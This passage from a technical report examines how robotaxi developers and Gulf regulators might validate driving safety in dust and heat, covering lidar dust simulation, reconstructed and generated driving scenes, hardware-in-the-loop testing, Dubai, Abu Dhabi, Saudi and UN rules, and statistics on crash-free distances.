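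Hadj-Bachir and colleagues then rebuilt the garage in a simulator, using the same distances and the lidar properties from the manufacturers' data sheets. As in the experiment, the simulated lidar detected both vehicles through thin dust and lost them in dense dust. They call this good agreement, but they judged it largely by comparing images, which they show only for the Ouster. They give no error figure for the number, position or brightness of the points. They filmed the real clouds but report no density measurements, so the comparison doesn't show whether ALDUS could predict what a lidar would detect in dust of a known density.

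ALDUS also treats dust as uniform spheres. Its developers suggest adding mixed materials, irregular grains and uneven clouds that change over time, such as the dust behind a moving vehicle.

The dense cloud was probably much thicker than most dust storms. When visibility is 200 metres, a car 16 metres away still returns about 53 per cent of its clear-air lidar signal. The published comparison therefore covers only dust that hides almost nothing or everything. Most storms would fall between these extremes, where a robotaxi might detect a pedestrian too late.

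### Rebuilding real drives

Reconstruction starts from recordings of a real street, so the simulation contains the buildings, kerbs and parked cars a taxi would encounter there. One popular technique, Gaussian splatting, represents the street as many soft coloured blobs and adjusts them until the rendered views match the recordings. The simulated car can then brake earlier or move sideways, and the software renders what its cameras would have recorded. *Cam2Sim* (2026) combines this technique with the CARLA simulator. In one urban scenario, a camera-based driving model's behaviour matched the real drives more closely with the reconstructed views than with CARLA's standard graphics.

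For the Gulf, it would make sense to reconstruct a street in clear air and add the dust afterwards. The 3D model provides the distance to every surface, which the dust calculation needs. A reconstruction made during a storm would probably include the haze as part of the walls and the road.

Researchers often check a reconstruction by running the same planner on real and rendered images. *RealEngine* (2025) reports that switching from real to rendered images changed planners' scores by only about 1 per cent. The gap was much larger in *DecoupleGS* (2026), which presents a competing simulator. A planner's average path error in that test was 0.76 metres with real images, 0.82 with DecoupleGS images and 1.15 with RealEngine images. The two tests used different planners and scores, and each team's simulator did well in its own test, so a developer should repeat the comparison with its own driving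 system before trusting either result.

*Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction* (2026) uses a harder test. The software reconstructs a scene from the front camera alone and renders the view from the car's front-left camera. The researchers then check whether a detector finds the same objects in the rendered images as in the real ones from that camera. A dust simulation needs a similar check, because an image can look convincing to a person and still change what a detector finds.

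### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model that generates both camera and lidar data. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce the lidar data its cars' sensors would record. Because of the video pretraining, the model can generate events that Waymo's fleet has never encountered.

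Engineers can control the simulation in three ways:

- Driving actions let them replay a situation with a different decision, such as pulling out instead of giving way.
- The scene layout sets the roads, traffic lights and other road users.
- Text changes the weather or time of day, or describes an entirely new scene.

The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into matching camera and lidar data. One of Waymo's examples uses a video from Death Valley. An engineer preparing for the Gulf could, in principle, start with a video of a dusty street in Kuwait.

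The announcement shows a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and a palm-lined street covered in snow, but no sandstorm. It doesn't report how closely the simulated sensor data match real sensor data in such events. The simulated lidar data are less certain than the simulated camera images, because video shows what dust looks like but not how much laser light it reflects back to the sensor. Waymo may be able to check the lidar simulation against recordings of real dust, since it said in 2016 that its cars would keep recording while they waited for a storm to pass.

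*HelloWorld* (2026) describes a similar model that generates seven matching camera views and can add lidar data. It also starts from a general video model. Each new frame depends on earlier ones, so small mistakes can build up over a long simulation until, for example, a kerb drifts into the road. HelloWorld therefore trains partly on its own imperfect output. Waymo reports that a more efficient version of its model stays realistic over longer scenes, but doesn't explain how.

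Text prompts are an imprecise way to specify dust. In *X-World* (2026), which generates multi-camera video, text mainly changes the overall appearance, including the weather. A prompt such as "thick dust" could mean a visibility of 100 metres or 800. The developer would have to measure the visibility in the generated video and check that the lidar data match it.

### Generating new road layouts

The simplest way to create a new road is to edit a real map, for example by adding a lane to a roundabout. Software can also assemble roads from straights, curves and junctions, choosing the dimensions at random within set limits. A neural network trained on real maps can produce less regular layouts, but it tends to repeat what is common in those maps. A network trained on maps of the Bay Area, for example, may hardly ever produce a three-lane roundabout.

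Each layout must then pass several checks. The lanes must join without gaps, and every entry must lead to an exit. Software also checks that the markings, signs and priority rules, including those at roundabouts, follow the country's traffic laws.

Drivability depends on the car as well as the road. A car with a minimum turning radius of 5.5 metres can't follow a lane with a 4-metre radius (illustrative figures). Speed matters too, because sideways acceleration in a curve is speed² / radius. On a curve with a 20-metre radius, a car at 40 km/h needs 6.2 m/s² of grip. If sand reduces the available grip to 3 m/s², the car has to slow to about 28 km/h. A simple rule-based driver can try every route at a suitable speed. If it can't complete a route, an engineer should examine the road layout before blaming the automated driving system.

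These checks shouldn't remove every irregularity, since real roads have misplaced cones and markings hidden by sand. A developer can generate a legal road first, then add these defects and record which ones each test contains. If a world model generates images of the road, the developer also has to check that the lanes in them match the requested layout.

A generated road may be legal and drivable but still unlike any in Dubai. To check for this, the developer can compare lane widths, curve radii and distances between junctions with those on maps of the service area. Research on the realism of generated roads is limited. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only 11 dealt with the realism of roads and their surroundings, compared with 50 on the realism of traffic.

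### Heat, delay and faults in the real computer

Most simulations run on computers in cool data centres, so they can't show how heat affects the computer in the car. A hardware-in-the-loop test connects the car's computer to the simulator. The computer receives simulated sensor data and returns steering and braking commands, and the simulator moves the simulated car accordingly. If the developer puts the computer in a heated chamber, they can measure how much later it sends braking commands as it gets hotter.

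The simulator has to run in real time to show how slower processing in the heat delays braking. Many simulators can pause after each frame until the driving software responds. If heat raises the processing time from 100 to 143 milliseconds, a simulator in that mode waits, and the simulated car brakes as early as it would on a cool day.

Developers can also inject faults directly. The test rig in *FaultGene* (2026) delays sensor data and counts a frame as lost when the delay exceeds what the perception software can accept. The rig can also misalign the sensors and flip individual bits in the processors. A developer could heat the computer in a chamber, measure the resulting delays, and then reproduce them in thousands of simulated crossings without heating it again.

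*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) applies the same kinds of alteration to sensor data from recordings, hardware-in-the-loop tests and a real vehicle. A program alters each image or lidar scan before it reaches the driving software. In one of the lidar effects, the chance that a point is kept depends on its distance, much as in fog. Using the same alterations in all three settings helps a developer check whether the cheaper tests predict what happens in the car.

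Because injected data bypass the sensors, the test won't detect an overheating lidar unless the lidar is in the chamber too. The chamber also needs realistic airflow, because a fan that cools the computer better than the car does would hide overheating. Lambertenghi and colleagues found only two studies that tried to reproduce the timing of the computing hardware, so developers have little published work to base such tests on.

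### Separating weather from everything else

Even with real bad-weather data, it can be hard to tell how wrong a simulation is. In *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained car detectors on clear-weather recordings from Beijing, then tested them in real fog and snow and on clear recordings that software had altered to imitate those conditions. The camera detector scored 7.9 in real fog but at least 22.7 in simulated fog, so the simulation overstated its performance. The simulation understated the lidar detector's performance in light snow, with a score of 54.1 in real snow and no more than 33.2 in simulated snow.

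But the real and simulated weather came from different drives, so the comparison mixes differences between the scenes with differences between simulation and reality. The same problem affects DAWN's sandstorm photographs.

Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, show how misleading such differences can be. They tested five lidar detectors on two sets of winter recordings from North America and found that the detectors generally did better as the snow got heavier. In one of the sets, removing the snowflakes from the lidar data improved detection by an average of 6.72 per cent, so the falling snow did make detection worse. But even with the snowflakes removed, the detectors still tended to do better in the recordings with heavier snow.

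The likely reason was snow lying on the cars. Each car returned more lidar points in the heavier snow, even though the cars were not significantly closer in the set where distance mattered most. A layer of snow makes a car slightly bigger and scatters light more evenly than smooth paint, so more light returns to the lidar. A simulation that adds only falling snow would miss this effect. Settled dust might have a similar effect on a dark, shiny car, but it might also make the car harder to distinguish from a sandy background.

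Combining results from different distances can mislead in the same way. In the table below, a detector does worse in dust at both distances, but its total is better in dust. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Clear air | Dust |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians within 30 m | 190 of 200 detected (95%) | 680 of 800 detected (85%) |
| Pedestrians beyond 30 m | 480 of 800 detected (60%) | 60 of 200 detected (30%) |
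| All pedestrians | 670 of 1,000 detected (67%) | 740 of 1,000 detected (74%) |

The dusty recordings have a higher total only because most of their pedestrians were close. This could easily happen if the clear recordings came from a wide main road and the dusty ones from narrow residential streets. Traffic can differ even on the same streets, since people may stay at home or drive more slowly in dust, so testers should match road users by type, distance and how much of each one is hidden.

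### A test of the simulation gap

A developer could start by placing visibility meters along a few streets in the service area, at about the height of the car's sensors. The meters have to be independent of the car, because a dust simulation needs an input that doesn't come from the sensor whose output it predicts. Yang and Bos graded snowfall by counting snow points in the lidar data, which suited their study but wouldn't meet this requirement.

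The test car would record each street in clear air and during dust storms, with a parked car and mannequins in light and dark clothes at known distances. Its operators would also log the wind, the sun's position and the dirt on the sensor windows. Suppose they record 20 storms (all the numbers in this test are illustrative). They use 12 to tune the simulation, freeze its settings, and then predict the other eight from the meter readings and the logged conditions. They don't readjust the dust density for those eight storms, because doing so could make even a poor simulation match them.

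All the data from a given storm has to go in either the tuning set or the test set. Two lidar scans taken a second apart are almost identical, so putting one in each set would make prediction look far too easy.

The comparison should start with the raw sensor data, such as the number of false lidar points and the contrast in the images, and then cover the distance at which the system first detects each mannequin. Suppose this distance is 60 metres in the simulation but 50 metres in the real test. A car that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s² could stop within 60 metres from about 80 km/h. If the developer allowed that speed, a real car driving at it would hit a stationary obstacle at about 36 km/h. The developer should report errors for each storm separately, because an error of +10 metres in one storm and −10 metres in another would average out to zero.

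The last comparison is between the car's decisions in real and simulated driving, including when it brakes and whether it stops in time. Testers could do the real tests with a soft dummy at a closed site in natural dust, then reproduce each run in simulation. The table gives possible results for 100 crossings.

| | Real car stops in time | Real car fails to stop in time |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car stops in time | 85 | 4 |
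| Simulated car fails to stop in time | 5 | 6 |

The simulation is right in 91 per cent of crossings but misses four of the ten real failures. The developer should therefore set separate limits for missed failures and false alarms before running the test. It should also repeat each simulation several times, because some simulators give different results from identical settings.

Comparisons this complete are uncommon. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that only 61 of the 235 studies measured more than one of four things: sensor or perception accuracy, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes. No robotaxi operator in the Gulf appears to have published a comparison of simulated and real dust.

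### Training on simulated dust

Simulated dust can also supply training data. A simulator records the position of every pedestrian automatically, including those that people would struggle to label in a real dusty image. Yang, Liu and colleagues found that adding their simulated rain to the training data improved detection in real rain scenes from Waymo's dataset. *NeuralSRender* (2026) used software to make CARLA's images more realistic before training a detector on them, and the detector's score on real photographs rose from 35.1 to 40.6. The score fell to 30.9 with a version of the software that used only depth information, so processing the images can also make training worse.

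A network trained on simulated dust may learn the simulator's errors. If every simulated dust cloud has the same smooth texture, the network can learn to ignore that texture and still fail in real, uneven dust. It would score very well on more dust from the same simulator, so that test would not reveal the problem.

Wang and colleagues found signs of this problem with snow. Training a lidar detector on simulated bad weather instead of clear weather raised its score in one type of simulated moderate snow from 22.7 to 32.3, but lowered its score in real moderate snow from 58.2 to 39.9. These figures may be unreliable, because several fog results are identical in experiments that should differ, which suggests a copying error. The simulated training data also came from only a few drives, and mixing them with clear-weather data might have worked better.

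A developer that trains on simulated dust therefore needs to test on real dust recordings that it hasn't used to tune the simulator or train the network. Testing on a second simulator is also useful, but both simulators may model dust as round grains spread evenly through the air. If engineers keep changing the network after seeing its results on the same eight storms, those storms gradually become training data too, and the developer has to record new ones.

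## Track tests, local road tests and permits in the Gulf

Before a regulator lets a car drive without a human at the wheel, it usually wants results from tests of the real car as well as from simulation. Developers can test the car on a closed track or on public roads.

### What tracks and local roads can show

On a test track, engineers control what happens. A motorised platform can pull a soft dummy into the lane when the car is exactly 30 metres away, twenty times in a row (illustrative figures). If the car fails to stop in time on only one run, the engineers can rule out the dummy's movement as the cause. They can also spread sand on the asphalt and measure how well the car brakes.

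A climate chamber can produce extreme heat, but realistic dust is much harder to create. Engineers can raise a cloud by driving a lorry over loose ground, but it will be far smaller than a storm. Suppose, for illustration, that the cloud is 10 metres deep and hangs between the car and a dummy 50 metres away. To obscure the dummy as much as a storm with 200 metres of visibility would, the cloud has to be five times as dense as the storm, equivalent to a visibility of 40 metres. The camera loses about the same contrast in both cases, but the lidar receives a strong reflection from the face of the dense cloud, whereas in the storm it receives weaker reflections from dust all along the beam, especially near the sensor. A car that brakes for a phantom obstacle on the track might therefore not brake in the storm, or vice versa.

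Testing on local roads exposes a car to local drivers, which a test track can't do. Test staff can circle a roundabout at a set speed, but they can't show how often drivers in Dubai indicate before leaving it. Public roads also have drifting sand and detours that nobody arranged for the test. However, conditions on public roads never repeat exactly. If a car hesitates at a roundabout and engineers change its software, they have to recreate the event on a track or in simulation to see whether the change worked.

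Developers cannschedule a natural dust storm for a test on a track or a road. If an illustrative 15 storms a year were spread evenly over the calendar, the chance of one starting would be about 4 per cent on a chosen day and about one in four during a week's track booking. The odds are better in the dusty season, but a developer still needs a car, a crew, dummies and visibility meters on call for months, and permission to start testing within hours of a forecast.

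### Dubai Mobility Labs

The RTA opened a test centre called Dubai Mobility Labs in September 2026 (WAM, 2026). It is in Dubai Silicon Oasis, a technology district, and its tests extend onto public roads towards the desert area of Al Qudra. DEKRA, a German testing and inspection company, will run it for the first three years.

The multi-purpose testing area can recreate 195 of the centre's 248 scenarios, according to Gulf News. The original design included 143 of these, and later improvements added 52. The remaining 53 scenarios presumably take place on the public roads.

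The scenarios cover other road users, changing traffic and "environmental factors", but neither report gives a dust level, a temperature or a pass mark. The RTA doesn't appear to have published a list of the scenarios, so outsiders can't tell whether any involve dust, or whether that dust would be natural, artificial or simulated. The roads towards Al Qudra could be especially useful because developers could keep their equipment at the centre and drive into the desert when a storm approached.

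The centre opened about six months after driverless taxis began commercial service in Dubai. The announcements give no dates or results for the trials developers had already held there. They also do not make clear whether a car must pass the centre's tests before the RTA will license it.

### Dubai's local tests and the trials in China

Dubai has had rules for test runs since 2019, according to the UAE Government's *Use of autonomous vehicles* (2025). Its 2023 law on self-driving vehicles requires an operator to have a licence for the vehicle and a separate permit for the service, as PwC's *Dubai Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Law and recent regulatory developments* (2026) explains.

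Administrative Resolution 939, which the RTA adopted in November 2025, specifies what evidence the vehicle needs. The law firm Bracewell (2026) lists these requirements among others:

- a manufacturer's certificate that the vehicle has completed successful road trials in its country of origin or another approved jurisdiction
- evidence that it conforms to the relevant UAE or Gulf standards
- operational tests in Dubai that demonstrate safety under local climatic conditions, with the trial data shared with the RTA and any problems resolved to its satisfaction.

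The third requirement means that a developer can't rely on Chinese or American results alone. But "local climatic conditions" could mean a July afternoon or a mild January morning. WeRide began a trial in Dubai in December and launched there in March, so its local tests before the launch included no summer heat unless it had tested in the city earlier. It did have several summers of experience in Abu Dhabi, which has a similar climate.

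The summaries of the resolution by Bracewell, PwC and Gulf News (*RTA sets safety, licensing and operational standards for self-driving vehicles*) give no minimum temperature, maximum visibility, test distance or pass mark. According to PwC, operators must also keep meeting performance standards that the RTA publishes on its website, and some of the detail comes in manuals, so a dust limit could be added without a new law.

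The resolution requires operators to install software updates promptly, but an update can change how the car behaves in dust. The three summaries don't mention whether the operator must then repeat its local tests.

The RTA also sent a nine-member technical team to observe tests in the Chinese cities of Guangzhou, Xi'an, Guiyang and Suzhou for the 2025 Dubai World Challenge, a competition with a $3 million prize fund. Dubai Media Office's *RTA Reviews China Field Tests for 2025 Self-Driving Challenge* describes tests of a robotaxi, two driverless buses, a logistics vehicle and a boat. Each underwent five stationary tests, which included checks of blind spots and emergency features. Each land vehicle also completed 17 tests in public traffic, including at roundabouts. Controlled tests covered encounters with pedestrians, stop-and-go driving and remote operation.

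The blind-spot results should apply in Dubai if the vehicle keeps the same sensors in the same positions. A roundabout test in Guangzhou can show that a car follows its lane and gives way, but not that it can predict drivers in Dubai. The description includes no scores and no tests in dust or extreme heat. Tests like these could help the RTA decide which vehicles to bring to Dubai, where developers would still have to test them in the local climate and traffic.

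### Permits and monitoring elsewhere in the UAE

Most Gulf rules require evidence of safety, but the published accounts of them don't specify what result is good enough. Saudi Arabia is an exception, because its technical regulation contains numerical limits for avoiding collisions.

| Rules | Status | Evidence or monitoring required | Published threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubai's Resolution 939 | Adopted in November 2025 | Trials abroad and tests in Dubai's climate | None reported |
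| Abu Dhabi's driverless permits | First issued in November 2025 | Local sensor, performance and traffic tests, then live monitoring | None reported |
| Ras Al Khaimah's Law 1 of 2026 | Issued in January 2026 | Continuous monitoring and periodic reports | None reported |
| UAE federal rules on self-driving vehicles | Cabinet approval in September 2026 | Inspection and licensing, with no test details reported | None reported |
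| Saudi technical regulation | Due to apply from April 2026 | Technical documents, track tests and public-road tests | Limits for avoiding collisions |

Abu Dhabi regulates self-driving vehicles through permits instead of a separate law. In July 2026, its transport regulator opened a control room that tracks the vehicles' movements, routes and speeds, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi launches first dedicated licence plates for self-driving cars* (2026). The regulator's digital platform also logs incidents and violations in real time, according to Bracewell.

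A regulator could use live monitoring to spot unsafe driving in dust before it causes a crash. Suppose a robotaxi drives at 80 km/h while a nearby visibility meter reads 100 metres. If there is no incident, the trip won't appear in an incident log, but the regulator could still find it by comparing the car's speed with the meter reading. Abu Dhabi doesn't appear to have published whether it makes such comparisons.

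Ras Al Khaimah, a smaller northern emirate, requires vehicles to switch automatically to a safe mode when they can't continue driving themselves (WAM, 2026). The requirement doesn't help if the car fails to recognise that the dust is too thick. The law lets the emirate's transport authority issue more detailed rules, which could include a visibility limit.

The UAE Cabinet approved federal rules for self-driving vehicles on 2 September 2026. The rules cover inspection, registration, licensing and the testing of new technology, and set out the duties of agents, operators and passengers, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE approves federal law regulating self-driving vehicles* (2026). The article gives no test conditions or pass marks.

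A separate set of traffic regulations, Cabinet Decision 174, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Cabinet issued it on 6 October, according to Gulf News' *UAE traffic rules 2027* (2026). It covers matters such as vehicle ownership, e-scooters and driving licences. The summaries in WAM (2026) and Khaleej Times' *New UAE traffic rules for 2027* (2026) mention no provisions for self-driving vehicles. This is consistent with Bracewell's account, in which the underlying traffic law leaves those vehicles to a separate Cabinet decision.

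### Saudi Arabia's numerical limits

Saudi Arabia's standards body, SASO, published its technical regulation for self-driving vehicles in October 2025. It covers Levels 4 and 5 and defines unreasonable risk as a risk higher than that of a human-driven vehicle in comparable service. It also sets limits for specific manoeuvres based on time to collision, which is the time left before two road users would collide if neither changed speed.

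The main limit applies when another road user enters the car's path. For cars whose passengers are seated and belted, the regulation's figures fit this formula:

time to collision = closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.25 seconds

For a pedestrian, the first term is the car's stopping distance when braking at 6 m/s², divided by its initial speed. The 0.25 seconds allows for the delay before the brakes reach full force. At 60 km/h, the limit is 1.64 seconds, or about 27 metres, so the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who steps into its path at that distance or farther away.

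SASO requires vehicles to meet these limits whatever the environmental conditions, which is demanding on a sandy road. If sand reduced braking to 3 m/s² (an illustrative figure), a car travelling at 60 km/h would need a time to collision of about 3 seconds, instead of 1.64, to stop before reaching the pedestrian. Driving more slowly wouldn't solve this, because the limit is also shorter at lower speeds. At 30 km/h, the car would need 1.64 seconds, but the limit is 0.94. The car would have to steer around the pedestrian or stay off such roads.

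Two conditions narrow the requirement. First, the scenarios apply only when they are relevant to the operational design domain, so a manufacturer could exclude thick dust but would then have to show that the car recognises the boundary. Second, the road user must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before entering the car's path. At 60 km/h, this means the pedestrian must be visible from about 39 metres away. When visibility is 200 metres, a dark object 39 metres away keeps about 46 per cent of its clear-air contrast. A person could still see it, so the manufacturer would struggle to argue that dust had hidden the pedestrian.

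In towns, the car must also avoid hitting pedestrians in clear view who cross at up to 5 km/h when it is travelling at up to 60 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before any impact. These limits are easy to test on a track, but the tests don't show how often the car will meet dangerous situations on the road or brake for dust when nothing is in its way.

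The manufacturer must also document the environmental conditions the car needs and the working range of each variable it senses. Inspectors then use targeted checks and tests to confirm that the documents match the car. The regulation's lists of road situations include animals standing in the lane or moving into it, so they cover camels at least in general terms.

Gibson Dunn's *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles in Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes two kinds of physical test. Track tests reproduce conditions from the manufacturer's defined operational design domain, and real-world tests take place on public roads. The transport authority also required operators to take part in a supervised pilot. In late October 2025, it announced that a pilot with more than 1,000 users had been a success. WeRide had begun trials in Riyadh that May, so it had a summer's experience there before the announcement.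 However, the number of users doesn't show how the cars performed in heat or dust.

Once a self-driving vehicle is approved in Saudi Arabia, its owner bears key legal duties and liability under amendments to the traffic rules in force since June 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *Saudi Arabia’s latest AV amendments* (2026).

### The UN rules

The United Nations combines several kinds of evidence because no single test can cover every situation. On 24 June 2026, its vehicle-standards forum approved Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and a corresponding UN Regulation, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

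GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) outlines the requirements of the Global Technical Regulation. The manufacturer must have a safety management system, the organisation and procedures it uses to find and control hazards. The manufacturer must also test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and assemble the results into a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its stated use. After deployment, it must keep monitoring the vehicles and reporting on their safety.

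Audits, track tests, road tests and in-service monitoring could make up for one another's gaps in assessing how a car handles dust. If no storm arrives during the road tests, auditors can still check how the developer chose its visibility limit and whether it has a plan for testing in the next storm. Track tests can confirm that the car stops when its visibility monitor raises an alarm. In-service monitoring can then show how the car behaves in natural dust, but by then it may be carrying passengers, so a developer shouldn't use monitoring as a substitute for tests it could have done with a safety driver.

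The summaries give no maximum crash rate or visibility limit. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes an approach based on the safety case and the safety management system. This approach can cover hazards that regulators didn't anticipate, but inspectors have to judge whether the evidence is good enough. Saudi Arabia's numerical limits leave less to judgement, but they apply only to the manoeuvres listed.

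The two texts have different legal status, though some news reports describe both simply as adopted. The Global Technical Regulation takes effect through each participating country's own legislation, as Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains. Draft UN Regulation No. 185 was still awaiting final adoption in November 2026. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the countries in the relevant agreement and gave them six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth object, the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027, though individual countries can opt out.

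Countries in that agreement recognise one another's approvals, which saves developers from repeating tests. But an approval based on tests in northern Europe would contain little evidence about Gulf dust, so a Gulf regulator would still have reason to ask for local tests. Gulf states can also borrow from UN rules in their own laws. SASO already uses an older UN rule, Regulation No. 157, for lane changes and for pedestrians on motorways.

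Guidance on applying the new rules was also before the forum at its 16–20 November meeting. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), it covers what evidence manufacturers should provide, how to choose test environments and how to structure the safety case.

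## How much evidence would be enough

The published accounts of the Gulf's rules give no maximum crash rate for driving in dust or heat. If a regulator set one, a developer could try to show that its vehicles meet it by driving them far enough without a crash, but that distance would be very long for rare conditions.

### What a record without crashes proves

Suppose crashes happen independently, at an average rate of r per kilometre. The chance of driving n kilometres without one is exp(−r × n). The 95 per cent upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

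exp(−r × n) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

A self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

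Dubai's robotaxis had driven more than 4 million kilometres by 19 August 2026, according to WAM's *Dubai Robotaxi surpasses 4 million kilometres, satisfaction reaches 97%* (2026). The report gives no crash count. If there had been no injury crashes, the upper limit on the injury crash rate would be 3 divided by 4 million, or 0.75 per million kilometres. If, say, 1 per cent of the distance was in dust, only 40,000 kilometres would count towards the limit for dust, and that limit would be 75 per million kilometres.

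To show that the injury crash rate in dust is below 1 per million kilometres, the cars would need to drive 3 million kilometres in dust without an injury crash. If 1 per cent of driving is in dust, that means 300 million kilometres in all. If each of the 48 cars in active operation drove 200 kilometres a day (again illustrative), this would take about 86 years, compared with about four years for a thousand cars.

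One injury crash during testing would raise the required distance in dust from 3 million kilometres to 4.7 million. The car also has to be much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate is 0.5 injury crashes per million kilometres, half the target, it has only a 22 per cent chance of driving 3 million kilometres without one. At 0.1 per million, the chance is 74 per cent.

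Dubai's total is also weaker evidence than it looks. It averages about 525 kilometres for each of the 7,613 passenger trips. If, for illustration, the average trip was 10 kilometres, passengers were on board for only about 2 per cent of the distance. The cars presumably drove much of the rest during trials with a safety driver, who may have prevented crashes. The total also appears to combine cars from Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai. If each company's cars drove a third of the distance, the limit for each automated driving system would be 2.25 per million kilometres instead of 0.75.

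The 97 per cent satisfaction rate is not evidence of safety either. Even at 75 injury crashes per million kilometres, only about one 10-kilometre trip in 1,333 would involve one, so nearly all passengers would arrive unhurt.

### When kilometres count for less

The 3/n limit assumes that each kilometre is an independent test, but cars in the same storm meet similar dust, and those from one developer usually run the same software. If that software fails to detect pedestrians in dark clothes in that dust, all the developer's cars have the same weakness. If none of them meets such a pedestrian, the developer learns little more from sending, say, 20 cars than from sending five.

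A cautious developer can count storms instead of kilometres. Suppose the 40,000 dusty kilometres came from ten storms (illustrative) and no car had an injury crash. The upper limit on the share of storms that would cause an injury crash is then 26 per cent. Showing that the share is below one in 100 would take about 300 storms without an injury crash, or 20 years at an illustrative 15 storms a year. Counting storms is probably too strict, because cars in the same storm still encounter different streets and road users. The developer should report the results by storm and by kilometre. Driving in several cities adds storms, although a single shamal can cover more than one city.

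Another assumption is that the software stays the same. A developer that updates it every month and counts only the current version's kilometres starts from zero 12 times a year. Waymo combines results across software and hardware versions, and points out that dividing the distance between versions makes differences harder to detect. A developer can justify counting kilometres driven by an older version by running both versions on the same recorded storms. If the new version detects any pedestrian later than the old one did, the older kilometres no longer show how the car performs.

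The developer also has to record correctly how far its cars drive in dust. If it uses airport reports to classify kilometres as dusty, but the air on the street was clear for half of them, the true distance in dust is 20,000 kilometres and the limit doubles to 150 per million. Operators may also, sensibly, park their cars when the dust is thickest, which leaves a record of driving only in thinner dust. The developer should therefore log distance by visibility band.

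### Near misses and simulation

Near misses are more common than crashes, so a developer can measure their rate sooner. The developer might count every time a car comes within one second of hitting someone. If this happened 20 times in 40,000 kilometres of dust, the rate would be 500 per million kilometres. If one near miss in 1,000 leads to an injury crash, the estimated crash rate is 0.5 per million kilometres. All these numbers are illustrative.

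A crash rate estimated from near misses depends on the assumed ratio of near misses to crashes. Suppose there is one crash per 1,000 near misses in clear weather, but one per 100 in dust. Using the clear-weather ratio would then give an estimate of 0.5 crashes per million kilometres in dust, when the true rate is 5. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian also doesn't record how close it came to them. Roadside radar could detect some of these near misses.

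Simulation can supply crashes that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. However, human crashes don't include failures peculiar to automated driving systems, such as braking for a phantom obstacle. The result also depends on how much the simulation differs from reality. A developer therefore can't simply add simulated kilometres to real ones.

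### Borrowing from other cities

Bayesian statistics lets a developer combine new evidence with what it already knows. The developer expresses that knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible crash rate. It can base the prior on driving in other cities and give that record less weight if the conditions differ.

Suppose an operator has driven 40,000 kilometres in dust in Dubai and 2 million in Chinese cities without an injury crash. It multiplies the Chinese distance by a weight between 0 and 1, then adds the Dubai distance. With a prior that treats all crash rates as equally likely before any driving, the upper limit on the injury crash rate is 3 divided by this total. The table also shows the limit with one injury crash in Dubai, which is 4.74 divided by the same total. All the inputs are illustrative.

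| Weight of the Chinese record | Combined distance in dust | Limit with no crash in Dubai | Limit with one crash in Dubai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 km | 75 per million km | 119 per million km |
| 0.1 | 240,000 km | 12.5 per million km | 20 per million km |
| 1 | 2,040,000 km | 1.5 per million km | 2.3 per million km |

Full weight reduces the limit by a factor of about 50, but only because the developer has assumed that dust is equally dangerous in both places. One crash in Dubai would make that assumption doubtful, because if the true rate were 2.3 per million kilometres, there would be only about a 9 per cent chance of a crash in 40,000 kilometres. After a crash, the developer should reduce the weight and investigate whether Dubai is different.

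Whoever evaluates the car should decide how much weight to give its Chinese record before seeing the Dubai results, and could justify that weight by comparing the car's performance in the two places. If the car detects mannequins at the same distances in Beijing and Dubai when visibility is the same, the Chinese record deserves a high weight for detection, but still a low one for predicting what Dubai drivers will do.

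Waymo's driving in Phoenix would be a good source of evidence for a robotaxi service in the Gulf, but Waymo doesn't have one. Baidu and WeRide can't use Waymo's record because their cars have different sensors and software. They can use their own driving in China, but they don't appear to have published how much of it was in dust.

A more cautious method, conservative Bayesian inference, starts from a limited belief that the developer can defend, such as 90 per cent confidence that the car meets its target, and assumes the least favourable prior consistent with it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compares this method with other priors and with conventional statistics, using an example with 43 deaths. All of them require a prohibitively long driving distance. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post from December 2025, a researcher who has worked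 on the problem writes that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on the confidence the developer could justify beforehand. Developers who borrow evidence therefore still need evidence, much of it to justify the prior.

### What Waymo's record establishes

Waymo has the most detailed public record of driverless safety. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles, or about 437 million kilometres, without a human driver in five American areas. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. It adjusts the human crash rates to reflect where its cars drive most in each city and to account for injury crashes not reported to the police.

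In three of the areas, Waymo recorded no serious crashes. The table compares the 3/n limit with the human rate, both per million miles.

| Area | Driverless miles | Upper limit for Waymo | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

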